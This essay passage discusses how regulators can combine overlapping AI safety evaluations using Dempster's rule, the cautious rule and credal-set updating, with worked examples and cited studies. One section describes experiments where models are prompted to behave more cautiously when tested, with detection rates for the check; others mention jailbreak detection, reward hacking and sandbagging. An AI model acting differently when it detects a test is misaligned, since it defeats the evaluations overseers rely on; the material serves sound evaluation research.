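Suppose a third evaluator, C, also passes the model with a weight of 0.8, but C ran no tests and only reread A's transcripts using A's grading script. Nobody has learned anything new about the model, yet Dempster's rule moves the interval for "safe" from [0.615, 0.769] to [0.906, 0.943]. It also lowers the probability that B's evaluation was sound from 0.231 to 0.057, although nobody has re-examined B's work.

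The rule treats A's and C's evaluations as independent, so it gives only a 0.04 chance that both are unsound. The actual chance is still 0.2, because any fault in A's evaluation is also a fault in C's.

Evaluators often share only part of their evidence. C might reuse A's transcripts but grade them afresh. Say the transcripts represent the model's behavior fairly with probability 0.9, and each grading is then sound with probability 0.889, which gives each evaluation its 0.8. The probability that at least one of the two evaluations is sound is 0.9 × (1 − 0.111²) = 0.889. Adding B's failure gives these intervals:

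| Basis of C's pass | Probability that A's or C's evaluation is sound | Interval for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| New transcripts, new grading | 0.96 | [0.906, 0.943] |
| A's transcripts, new grading | 0.889 | [0.762, 0.857] |
| A's transcripts, A's grading | 0.8 | [0.615, 0.769] |

More evaluators would barely help in the middle row. The interval can't rise above [0.783, 0.870] however many of them regrade A's transcripts, because they all depend on the same 0.9.

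### The cautious rule

Dempster warned in 1967 that "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" are not independent sources. Denœux (2007) quotes this warning in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies* and proposes the cautious rule for such cases. The rule breaks each report into pieces of evidence, one for each set of answers the report supports, and keeps only the strongest piece for each set across all reports.

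A number w measures how much doubt a piece of evidence leaves, so a smaller w means stronger evidence. With two possible answers, the value for an answer X is:

w(X) = m(whole frame) / [m(X) + m(whole frame)]

Dempster's rule multiplies these numbers across reports, while the cautious rule takes the smallest.

| | w for "safe" | w for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |
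| Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Cautious rule | 0.2 | 0.4 |

To turn the last row back into masses, the analyst creates one report with 0.8 on "safe" and another with 0.6 on "unsafe", then combines them with Dempster's rule. The result is the original [0.615, 0.769], so C's copy has no effect. The cautious rule still deletes κ, the conflict between A and B, so it doesn't address critics' objection to that step.

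The rule also avoids counting A's evidence twice when it is already part of a merged report. Suppose a regulator first receives only the combined masses for A and B (0.615, 0.231 and 0.154) and later receives A's report separately. Applied to the merged report, the formula gives w = 0.2 for "safe" and w = 0.4 for "unsafe". Taking the smaller value of each w across the two reports leaves the merged result unchanged, whereas Dempster's rule would count A twice. This is useful when nobody can trace where information came from, as in the ad hoc wireless networks mentioned in *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization*.

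Like Dempster's rule, the cautious rule assumes that every source is reliable. It also requires every report to leave some weight on the whole frame. Denœux thinks this is a mild requirement, since even a coin that looks fair is never known to be perfectly balanced.

The larger drawback of the cautious rule is that it discards independent evidence. It counts ten independent passes with a weight of 0.3 each as a single pass of 0.3, whereas Dempster's rule would give 0.97. The same happens with failures. Suppose an evaluator D runs new tests and confirms B's failure with a weight of 0.6. Combining A, B and D by Dempster's rule gives "safe" an interval of [0.390, 0.488], so "unsafe" becomes the better supported answer. The cautious rule still gives [0.615, 0.769], as though D had never reported. A regulator who used the cautious rule for every report would avoid overcounting copied passes but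 would miss independent confirmation of a danger.

Denœux compared the rules in a simulated classification task with two classes and ten measured features. Nine of the features had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 with one another, depending on the setting, and the tenth was independent. With 5,000 test cases per class, the unnormalised form of Dempster's rule performed better when the correlation was 0, and the cautious rule performed better at 0.5 and 0.9. An intermediate rule performed between the two in all three settings. The intermediate rule would give "safe" a mass of about 0.90 after two passes of 0.8, compared with 0.96 from Dempster's rule and 0.80 from the cautious rule. But someone has to choose where the intermediate rule sits between the other two, or learn it from past cases. *Combination of partially non-distinct beliefs* (Kallel and Le Hégarat-Mascle, 2010) proposes another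 rule for partly shared evidence.

### How much AI safety tests overlap

Some overlap between evaluators is obvious, as when METR based a review solely on Anthropic's own risk report. Overlap is harder to notice when two evaluators use different benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing.

In August 2026, two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They used a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is, how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and how well each model does. They then compared the benchmarks on the 134 models with complete scores.

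Three underlying traits accounted for 77% of the variation between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and one concerning harm that depends on context. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. If evaluator A used HarmBench and evaluator C used SORRY-Bench, C's pass would therefore have been fairly predictable from A's.

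Two sound tests of the same trait would also correlate strongly, because both would track the truth, so the correlation does not prove that these two benchmarks share errors. The overlap becomes a problem when the claim is broader than the trait the benchmarks measure. If "safe" means safe in actual use, and strict refusal is a poor guide to that, both benchmarks will mislead in the same way.

The benchmarks can also seem to disagree when they don't. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.77 and −0.67. A model that refuses almost everything will do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Entering these results as "safe" and "unsafe" would produce a high κ, although both result from the same tendency to refuse. Averaging the results doesn't solve this, because a model could raise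 its average by refusing more requests.

Another source of shared error is a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some instructions applied to every question and others only to some, such as those in the model's weakest category. The researchers looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as passing hard questions while failing easy ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, this check caught at least 80% of the runs in which the model changed its behavior on only some questions, but just 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout, because its answers then looked like those of an ordinary cautious model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to 94–97%.

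These models were following an instruction, so the experiment does not show how often models do this unprompted, or whether the check would detect a model trained to evade it. But the possibility alone limits what agreement between evaluators can establish. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. The arithmetic is then the same as for A's transcripts. Even if the evaluators share no data, staff or software, no number of passes can raise the interval for "safe" above [0.783, 0.870] unless B's failure is withdrawn. The problem affects B's failure less, because a model that hides bad behavior during tests has no reason to fake a failure.

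### The price of counting too much or too little

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, November 2026) compares the error from ignoring dependence with the error from overcorrecting for it. It uses artificial problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no answer and two independent sources that each issue three reports. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

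The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to. It also shows the error of three simple rules, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Count all reports | Count each source's first report | Count each source's majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
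| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.0447 corresponds to being wrong by about 21 percentage points, so throwing away good evidence can add more error than counting copies. At a dependence of 0.3, counting all three reports separately is still better than keeping only the first. Counting their majority verdict once is better than either method, both at 0.3 and at 0.6.

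All three rules combine evidence by Bayes' rule, so the study doesn't test Dempster's rule or the cautious rule directly. The cautious rule resembles counting each source once, but it needs no list of which reports share a source. It therefore applies the same correction to evidence from different sources, which doesn't need it.

Shao and colleagues also gave 2,976 of these problems to four commercial language models, with and without an instruction to count only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without the instruction. They followed it faithfully, which raised their error by 0.044 when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, so the instruction raised its error by 0.030 at a dependence of 0 and lowered it by 0.030 at a dependence of 1. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the evidence and repeated the starting probability.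 The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 for independent reports, although the model rarely followed it exactly.

It was safer to give the models a gentler note saying that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something. This note raised the error by at most 0.0002, but it helped Haiku less than the strict instruction did when dependence was high.

The problems gave the dependence as a number, which safety reports never do. In a follow-up on 998 problems, the researchers withheld that number and other details, and described the dependence only in words. The share of problems on which Opus 5.5 matched the exact probability fell from 100% to 32%, and Sol's share fell to 44%. Some loss was unavoidable because the exact answers depended on information the models didn't have. A regulator who asks a language model to merge safety reports faces a similar problem, and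 should at least tell the model which reports share data.

The study also quotes a formula for roughly estimating how many independent reports a set of overlapping benchmarks is worth. If errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, k reports are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so together they would be worth 2 / 1.89, or 1.06, independent reports if that correlation came entirely from shared errors. The true figure should be higher, since part of the correlation presumably comes from both benchmarks measuring the same trait correctly.

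### Dempster's rule on 1,000 human-rights cases

Direct tests of Dempster's rule on real evidence are harder to find. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used it to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases, given the facts of the case. A simple statistical model scored each paragraph between 0 and 1 based on its words. Saka turned each score into a mass function with 0.25 on "don't know", then used Dempster's rule to combine these mass functions into a prediction for the case.

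The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dempster's rule scored 0.541, Bayesian updating scored 0.817, and a plain average of the paragraph scores scored 0.834. When Dempster's rule led the system to commit to a single answer, that answer was wrong about three-quarters of the time. Saka recommends removing the rule.

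Saka's explanation is that Dempster's rule produces far too much certainty when it combines many confident, overlapping paragraphs. Cases averaged 20 to 25 paragraphs. This explanation is plausible, and a related result supports it. In one version of the system, plain Bayesian updating pushed 96% of cases to a probability of 0.000, and its AUROC fell to 0.68. Weakening each paragraph's influence in longer cases restored the AUROC to about 0.81. But Saka never varied the number of paragraphs for Dempster's rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure comes from length.

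Another likely cause is the base rate. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, and the word model was trained with each paragraph labelled with the verdict of its whole case. An uninformative paragraph should therefore score about 0.9. Dempster's rule doesn't adjust for the base rate, so it treats 0.9 as strong support for a violation. If the 0.75 of mass not assigned to "don't know" is divided according to the score, such a paragraph multiplies the odds of a violation by (0.675 + 0.25) / (0.075 + 0.25) = 2.85. Twenty-two uninformative paragraphs then produce odds of about ten billion to one, even if they are independent.

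The same calculation suggests why Dempster's rule failed at ranking cases as well as at estimating confidence. A case with ten paragraphs scoring 0.95 each has better evidence of a violation than one with thirty paragraphs scoring 0.85 each, which is below the base rate. Averaging ranks the first case higher, but Dempster's rule gives it odds of about 180,000 to one and the second about 460 billion to one, so the rule ranks cases partly by length. Because nine in ten cases were violations, a nearly random score that labels some cases "no violation" will be wrong about most of them.

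One of Saka's worked examples shows how much depends on which score counts as neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the nine paragraphs of a case in which the court had found a violation. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, and four were above 0.9.

| Method | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude's judgement of the whole case | 0.70 |
| Plain average | 0.791 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.121 |
| Dempster's rule, with 0.25 on "don't know" | 0.999 |

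The last figure comes from applying Saka's settings to the nine scores. Bayesian updating treated 0.898 as neutral, so a score of 0.70 counted as evidence against a violation. Dempster's rule treats 0.5 as neutral, which suits Claude's scores better, but its answer is still much more confident than Claude's own.

The study is therefore strong evidence against feeding dozens of raw scores into Dempster's rule, but much weaker evidence about how the rule performs when sources are separate and their masses describe only their own evidence. A fairer test would remove the base rate from each score, vary the number of paragraphs, and include the cautious rule. The paper recommends a case-sorting system designed by Saka, who is affiliated with JudicialMind and so may have a commercial interest in the comparison. But the cases are public, so others can repeat the test.

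Some developers have avoided Dempster's rule without testing it. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes an Oracle system that checks the claims of AI agents that investigate computer faults. The system uses a simple weighted score instead, partly because tool outputs from one investigation are not independent sources and partly because full combination would take too much computation.

### Conflict and ignorance as warning signs

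Dempster's rule does better at detecting trouble than at reaching a verdict. In February 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues used it in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* to predict when models that handle both images and text would make mistakes.

Their method works inside a single model, using the internal numbers, called features, that the model has just before it produces each word or part of a word. The method treats each feature as evidence for or against each possible choice, and gives evidence of strength e a mass of 1 − exp(−e). It combines the supporting evidence and the opposing evidence separately, and the conflict score is κ between the two totals. The ignorance score is high when the features provide little evidence against any of the choices. The method averages both scores over the whole response.

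Huang and colleagues tested four models on hallucinations, jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to break its rules), deliberately altered images, and inputs unlike the training data. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct responses from faulty ones.

| Type of failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
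| Altered images | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |
| All four | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.707 |

Conflict was a better sign of hallucinations than ignorance was, but ignorance was better for spotting unfamiliar inputs, which supports measuring them separately. The gains over other methods were large for altered images and unfamiliar inputs but tiny for hallucinations and jailbreaks. Results also varied between models. For jailbreaks of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, conflict scored only 0.535, while another detector scored 0.842.

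The method works where Saka's did not, even though a model's features are hardly independent. One difference is that every prediction uses the same number of features, and averaging removes most of the effect of a response's length. Another is that the scores only have to be higher for faulty responses than for correct ones, so a conflict of 0.48 doesn't have to be interpreted as a probability.

That makes the result hard to apply to A and B. Their κ is also 0.48, but without a record of earlier disagreements and how they turned out, nobody can tell whether 0.48 indicates a problem. Publishing κ with each combined interval would start such a record.

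### Effort in assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims supported by evidence. Several methods attach belief functions to these arguments. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, June 2026) estimates how much work these methods take.

Diemert and Weber estimated that assessing an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take 26 hours with a Dempster-Shafer method, 14 with a method based on ordinary probabilities, and 13 with Certus, their own method. They calculated these figures from a formula, without timing anyone, and assumed five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine. The Dempster-Shafer method requires two judgements about each piece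 of evidence, whether to accept it and how confident the assessor is, and the formula allows five minutes for each. If the second judgement took only one minute, the total would drop to about 17 hours.

The study did not compare accuracy, so it cannot show whether the extra work is worthwhile. With two or three safety reports, the arithmetic takes minutes, and most of the time would go into finding out what each report's 0.8 or 0.6 means and whether the evaluators shared data.

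### Applying these results to a few safety reports

Dempster's rule is much less likely to produce near certainty from three reports than from 25 paragraphs, but the base-rate problem can still occur. Suppose three evaluators know nothing about a model except that 90% of similar models are safe, and each puts 0.675 on "safe", 0.075 on "unsafe" and 0.25 on "don't know". Combining their reports with Dempster's rule counts the same base rate three times and gives an interval of [0.958, 0.977] for "safe". Evaluators should therefore report only what their own tests support, so that whoever combines the reports can add the base rate once.

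Despite the plain average's success on human-rights cases, a developer could also tilt its result by commissioning copies of a report, though less sharply than under Dempster's rule. Adding C's copy of A's report moves the average interval for "safe" from [0.4, 0.7] to [0.533, 0.8].

A better approach is to ask each evaluator for its transcripts, prompts, grading method and level of access, and to group reports that are based on the same material. The cautious rule can then combine reports within a group, and Dempster's rule can combine the groups. C's copy would have no effect, while D's independent failure would count in full. Grouping would not catch a model that recognises tests, because the resulting error affects every group.

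If the overlap is unclear, the regulator can calculate the result with both rules. For A, B and C, the cautious rule gives [0.615, 0.769] and Dempster's rule gives [0.906, 0.943]. A regulator who requires a belief of at least 0.8 would reject the model under the cautious rule and approve it under Dempster's rule. The regulator should find out where C's transcripts came from before using either result.

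## Whether to condition on each test, and what to do with the result

Fagin-Halpern conditioning applies ordinary conditioning to every probability function that a belief function allows, so a regulator does not have to choose between the two. The choice is between precise conditioning with a model of the evaluators' error rates, conditioning a full credal set once on all the results, and Dempster's rule. There is a serious argument for each, which depends on what the regulator knows and how the answer will be used.

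### One probability, with error rates

Precise conditioning suits a regulator who can estimate how common safe models are, how often evaluations are sound, and what results unsound evaluations produce. The estimates need not be exact, because a Bayesian can spread probability over the possible error rates and average the results.

Suppose again that 12 past evaluations proved unsound and that 9 of them had passed the model. A regulator who at first treated every pass rate as equally likely would now expect an unsound evaluation to pass about 71% of models. Averaged over the remaining uncertainty about that rate, A's pass and B's failure together have a probability of 0.107 if the model is safe and 0.101 if it is unsafe. The two reports almost cancel out, so a starting probability of 1/2 that the model is safe rises only to 0.51.

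Critics can object that the result still depends heavily on the starting probability. It is 0.11 if 10% of similar models are safe and 0.90 if 90% are. A Bayesian can reply that the right answer does depend on the base rate, so anyone using a method without one must be assuming something in its place. That is a good reply to users of Dempster's rule, but it doesn't help a regulator who has no idea whether the base rate is 10% or 90%. Such a regulator could report the result for several starting probabilities, which amounts to using a credal set.

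### Pearl's case against belief functions

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) argued that most decisions depend on the probability that a statement is true, whereas a belief function gives the probability that the evidence proves it. For example, an engineer deciding whether to replace a circuit component wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, not how likely it is that someone can prove it faulty.

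The two can differ widely when an argument proceeds by cases. Suppose a model will run in one of ten settings, and for each setting there is an argument of strength 0.9 that the model is safe there. By common sense, the belief in "safe" should be at least 0.9, whichever setting applies. Developers of belief-function systems at the time usually encoded such a rule as a mass of 0.9 on "either the model is not in this setting or it is safe". Combining all ten by Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, because a proof that covers every setting needs all ten arguments to hold. In Pearl's version, two rules with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7 give a belief of 0.63. Splitting the settings more finely lowers the belief further, even though it adds no evidence against the model.

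Pearl's other main objection is the "spoiled sandwich". Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Neither side of the coin proves that Paul will win, so the belief that he will is 0. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, the belief rises to 1/2, because one side of the coin would now prove it. Learning that it is turkey has the same effect. A reasonable degree of belief should lie between the values it would take under the two opposite assumptions, but this one is 0 when both of those values are 1/2. Dempster's rescaling does not cause this, because the example contains no conflict to delete.

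Someone who acts on such beliefs will pay for useless information. In the audit based on the three prisoners, Dempster conditioning raises the probability of "sound" from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever area the auditor names. Suppose that releasing a sound model gains 3 and releasing a flawed one loses 2. Before the audit, release has an expected value of −1/3, so the regulator withholds the model. After either statement, release appears to be worth 0.5, so the regulator would pay up to 0.5 to hear the statement and would then always release. But always releasing still has an expected value of −1/3, however the auditor chooses which area to name.

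Pearl also doubts that belief functions add anything once a prior is available. For each finding, the plausibilities of "safe" and "unsafe" act as likelihoods. A's are 1 and 0.2, and B's are 0.4 and 1. Multiplying them gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the reports favor "safe" by 2 to 1. With a prior of 1/2, the probability of "safe" is 0.667, the same as Dempster's rule gives when the prior enters as a third source. The masses contain more detail than the likelihoods, but that detail doesn't affect the result once there is a prior.

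Even so, Pearl thinks belief functions are useful for recording what people mean. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener's confidence to go up, not to fall to 20%. A mass of 0.2 on the statement and 0.8 on "don't know" represents this directly.

### What Shafer and Smets can answer

Shafer's defence limits the theory to one kind of problem. In a personal communication that Pearl quotes, he says belief functions are useful when the evidence gives probabilities for one question and a compatibility relation connects that question to another. For A, the probabilities concern whether the evaluation was sound, and the relation is that a sound evaluation gives the right verdict. Pearl infers that the relation must have no exceptions, which rules out both the argument from ten settings and evaluations that work only partly.

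Within those limits, the sandwich objection does not affect the combination of A and B. After A's pass, the belief in "safe" is 0.8. If B also passes the model with a weight of 0.6, the belief rises to 0.92, and if B fails it with the same weight, the belief drops to 0.615. The original 0.8 lies between the two, as Pearl's principle requires. The problem arises when someone conditions on a statement whose source may have chosen what to say, as in the audit, not when independent evaluators each report on the same question.

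Smets answered the worry about decisions by using belief functions to weigh the evidence and a pignistic probability to choose an action. This gives the regulator a usable number, but it does not solve the problem in the audit, where the pignistic probability also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after either statement.

A regulator sometimes wants the probability of proof. If the law places the burden of proof on the developer, the evidence has to establish safety, so a low belief in safety is a reason to refuse approval even if the model is probably safe. Pearl gives a similar example of a legitimate use, in which a reviewer might ask, years after a construction project, how likely it was that a certain decision had been unavoidable. But if a regulator weighs benefits against harms, Pearl's criticism still applies, and the regulator needs a prior as well as the belief to decide on a release.

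### Conditioning the whole credal set

Walley's argument for the generalised Bayes rule rests on bets with a refund. Consider a ticket that costs c and pays 1 if the model is safe, with the price returned if the model fails its test. Under a probability function p, the expected profit is:

p(pass) × [p(safe | pass) − c]

The lowest expected profit over the credal set is 0 exactly when the ticket's price c equals the lowest p(safe | pass) in the set, which is the generalised Bayes rule's lower limit. A higher limit would commit the regulator to paying prices after a pass that it had judged too high before the test, and a lower limit would make it refuse bets with a positive expected profit under every probability function in the set. For the analyst who started with [0.2, 0.8] and a test that 90% of safe and 30% of unsafe models pass, the lower limit after a pass was 0.43. If the ticket cost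 0.50, its lowest expected profit before the test would be 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.42 = −0.03.

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) turns a similar idea into an axiom about preferences. It assumes a decision-maker who judges every option by its worst expected result over the credal set. Suppose that, after a pass, some uncertain option is worth exactly as much as a fixed payment y. Under the axiom, a package that gives that option after a pass and y after a failure must also be worth exactly y before the test. If every function in the set gives a pass a positive probability, the only updating rule that satisfies this axiom is to condition every function on the pass.

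Grove and Halpern's seven requirements support the same conclusion. Only one rival rule meets the first six, and it keeps only the functions that had already given the result a probability of 1. It would keep no functions after a test whose result was in doubt.

Some critics consider conditioning every function too cautious, because it keeps functions that made the observed result very unlikely. Pires accepts that this is extreme but thinks it suits a conservative decision-maker, who would reject a probability function only if sure it was wrong.

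A more practical difficulty is that a vacuous interval never narrows. Walley's reply about nearly vacuous intervals does not help with A and B. If unsound evaluators decide by tossing a coin, the two reports multiply the odds of "safe" by only 2.25, so a starting interval of [0.01, 0.99] becomes [0.02, 0.996]. A regulator who uses this method needs real information about the base rate, as a Bayesian does, but a range is enough.

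The method also requires events to condition on. Pearl considers a source that splits its weight evenly between a statement and its opposite. The natural extension of Fagin-Halpern conditioning is to condition on each possibility and average the results, but this always gives the statement a belief of 1/2, regardless of the earlier evidence. The analyst should therefore condition on the event that B failed the model, using B's error rates, rather than on B's masses.

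### Dempster conditioning as a choice of the best fit

In 1993 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave Dempster conditioning its own axiomatic basis, which Pires summarises. They asked how to work out someone's preferences after an event from their preferences before it. One way is to compare packages that all pay the same amount if the event does not happen. That amount does not affect the comparison in standard expected utility theory, but it does for someone who judges by the worst case.

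In the audit, the auditor has told the regulator that "X is clean", but nobody knows δ, the probability that the auditor would say this about a sound model. One ticket pays 1 if the model is sound, and another pays 1 if it is not. A ticket's value is the fixed payment that could replace it in the package without making the package better or worse.

| Payment if the auditor had said "Y is clean" | Value of "sound" ticket | Value of "not sound" ticket | Implied probability of "sound" |
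|---|---|---|---|
| The best prize, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The worst prize, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same as the ticket's value | 0 | 1/2 | [0, 1/2] |

The package with the "sound" ticket pays 1 with probability δ/3 + (2 − δ)/3 = 2/3, whatever δ is. If a fixed payment c replaces the ticket, the package is worth (2 − δ)/3 + c(1 + δ)/3. This is lowest at δ = 1, where it equals (1 + 2c)/3. The two packages are equally good when (1 + 2c)/3 = 2/3, so the first value is c = 1/2.

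The top row is Dempster conditioning, the middle row is the geometric rule, and the bottom row is Pires's axiom, which leads to conditioning every probability function. Gilboa and Schmeidler favor the best prize because, they argue, it suits a pessimist, who is disappointed by whatever happened and imagines that the alternative would have been ideal. If the best prize lies outside the observed event, the worst functions for this person are those that make the event most likely. Dempster conditioning keeps only those functions, a selection rule that statisticians call maximum likelihood.

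This explains what the rule assumes, but gives a regulator little reason to adopt the rule. Nothing about the audit suggests that "Y is clean" would have been wonderful news. The axioms also concern conditioning on an event, so they do not support combining two uncertain reports. The argument from independently sound evaluations is still the better defence of combining them.

### Dropping only the poor fits

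The cut-off rule from the audit is a compromise between maximum likelihood and full conditioning, which drops nothing. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2021) gives axioms for this rule and lets the cut-off differ from one event to another, so a regulator can set it lower for a result from an unreliable source. Under the main new axiom, someone who keeps one function must also keep every function that gave the event a higher probability.

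Kovach illustrates the rule with colored balls, but the same numbers fit a failed safety test. Three investigators give these probabilities for the cause:

| Investigator | Reward hacking | Sandbagging | Test bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The credal set contains these three functions and all mixtures of them. An engineer then rules out a bug. Investigator 1 had given the bug's absence a probability of 0.9, investigator 2 had given it 0.8, and investigator 3 only 0.4. The rules differ in how much weight they still give to investigator 3.

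| Rule | Interval for reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Condition every function | [0.25, 0.75] |
| Keep functions at least 1/2 as likely as the best | [0.30, 0.75] |
| Keep functions at least 13/18 as likely as the best | [0.42, 0.75] |
| Move every function halfway to the best, then condition | [0.42, 0.62] |
| Keep only the best | 0.5 |

The fourth row follows a different compromise, from Cheng's (2019) *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*. This compromise pulls all the functions towards the best-fitting ones without eliminating any outright.

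A compromise between full conditioning and maximum likelihood can lead to a choice that neither supports. Under full conditioning, a cautious person would be indifferent between betting on reward hacking and on sandbagging, because both have a lower limit of 0.25. They would also be indifferent under maximum likelihood, which gives each 0.5. With a cut-off of 13/18, the lower limit is 0.42 for reward hacking and 0.25 for sandbagging, so reward hacking is the better bet. That seems sensible, since the investigator who most favored sandbagging over reward hacking had also expected a bug.

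With a cut-off, the regulator can also learn from a vacuous start. Suppose all it knows about how often unsound evaluations pass models is that 9 of 12 did. If it conditioned every possible rate and discarded none, the interval for "safe" would remain [0, 1]. A rate r gives this record a probability proportional to r⁹(1 − r)³, which is highest at r = 0.75. A cut-off of one half keeps the rates that give the record at least half that maximum probability, which are those from 0.59 to 0.88. With a prior of 1/2 for "safe", the reports from A and B then give an interval of [0.30, 0.63]. A cut-off of 0.15 gives [0.19, 0.71].

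The answer therefore depends on the cut-off, which the evidence again does not determine. It can also depend on the order of the results. Suppose one hypothesis gives two independent results probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a rival gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With a cut-off of one half, a regulator who considers the first result alone eliminates the rival. If the regulator considers both results together, the first hypothesis gives them a joint probability of 0.09 and the rival gives them 0.36, so the regulator eliminates the first hypothesis instead. Kovach calls this a primacy effect and shows that only full conditioning is sure to avoid it. A regulator who uses a cut-off should therefore apply it once, to all the results together.

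Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a more general rule, under which people keep the conditional beliefs they hold with most confidence and give up only those they hold with less. Full conditioning and maximum likelihood are both special cases, but the general rule avoids their problems with complete ignorance. A regulator might, for example, trust measured pass rates much more than any opinion about how common safe models are, and so give up the opinion first. Someone still has to rank the beliefs by confidence, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing a cut-off.

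### How people respond to advice of unknown quality

None of these rules describes well how people respond to a verdict of unknown reliability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave the verdict "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their answers. Only about half of them received details of the AI's training and accuracy. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

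People changed their opinions most when the AI contradicted a confident opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. On average, opinions did not change after an "over 21" recommendation if the initial probability of "over 21" was above about 0.62, or after an "under 21" recommendation if it was below about 0.31. The pattern was broadly the same with and without information about accuracy, but individuals varied, and only 47% of participants met the researchers' test for having such a threshold.

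Bayes' rule with fixed error rates produces nearly the reverse, with the largest change in the middle. If a recommendation triples the odds, a probability of 0.05 rises by 0.09, one of 0.5 rises by 0.25, and one of 0.95 rises by 0.03. Two non-Bayesian models predicted the average answers better than a distorted version of Bayes' rule did. One of them assumes that people move part of the way from their own belief to the nearest one that agrees with the advice, so someone who already agrees doesn't move.

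Because participants gave single probabilities, the experiment cannot show whether people keep a credal set or how they update one. It suggests that an official who reads A's pass and then B's failure will not follow any of the formal rules in weighing them. An official who already expects a pass may also give a second, independent pass almost no weight. Writing down the error rates and the calculation before the reports arrive would guard against this.

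### From an interval to a release decision

Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses 2, and holding the model back gives 0. If the probability of "safe" is p, release has an expected value of:

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Release is therefore better than holding when p is above 2/3. If the interval for p contains 2/3, the choice depends on how the interval is judged. Each table entry is the expected value of release. The credal interval is based on a prior of 1/2 and the assumption that the unsound evaluators' habits lie between 25% and 75%.

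| Part of the interval used | Dempster's rule, [0.615, 0.769] | Credal set, [0.475, 0.85] |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −0.154, hold | −0.575, hold |
| Midpoint | 0.077, release | −0.013, hold |
| Best case | 0.308, release | 0.55, release |

With only two possible answers, the midpoint of Dempster's interval is the pignistic probability, 0.692. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, and on Dempster's interval it leads to release unless the worst case gets more than two-thirds of the weight. A regulator can also minimize the largest possible regret, which is the amount by which the chosen action could fall short of the better one. With these payoffs, this always gives the same decision as the midpoint. Under a stricter standard, one action is preferred only if it has the higher expected payoff under every function in the set. That leaves both columns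 undecided, so a regulator who holds by default will act the same way as one who uses the worst case.

Judging safety by the worst case can count the same concern twice. If an unsafe release would be a disaster, the loss should already be set higher than 2, which raises the threshold for release. At the midpoint probability of 0.692, release stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds 2.25 times the gain, and using the lower limit of 0.615 reduces this to 1.6 times. A regulator who is unsure whether the loss from a bad release is 1.5 or 3 times the gain from a good one should settle that before arguing about pignistic probabilities. Using the worst case makes more sense as a response to poor evidence, because it gives developers a reason to pay for tests that narrow the interval.

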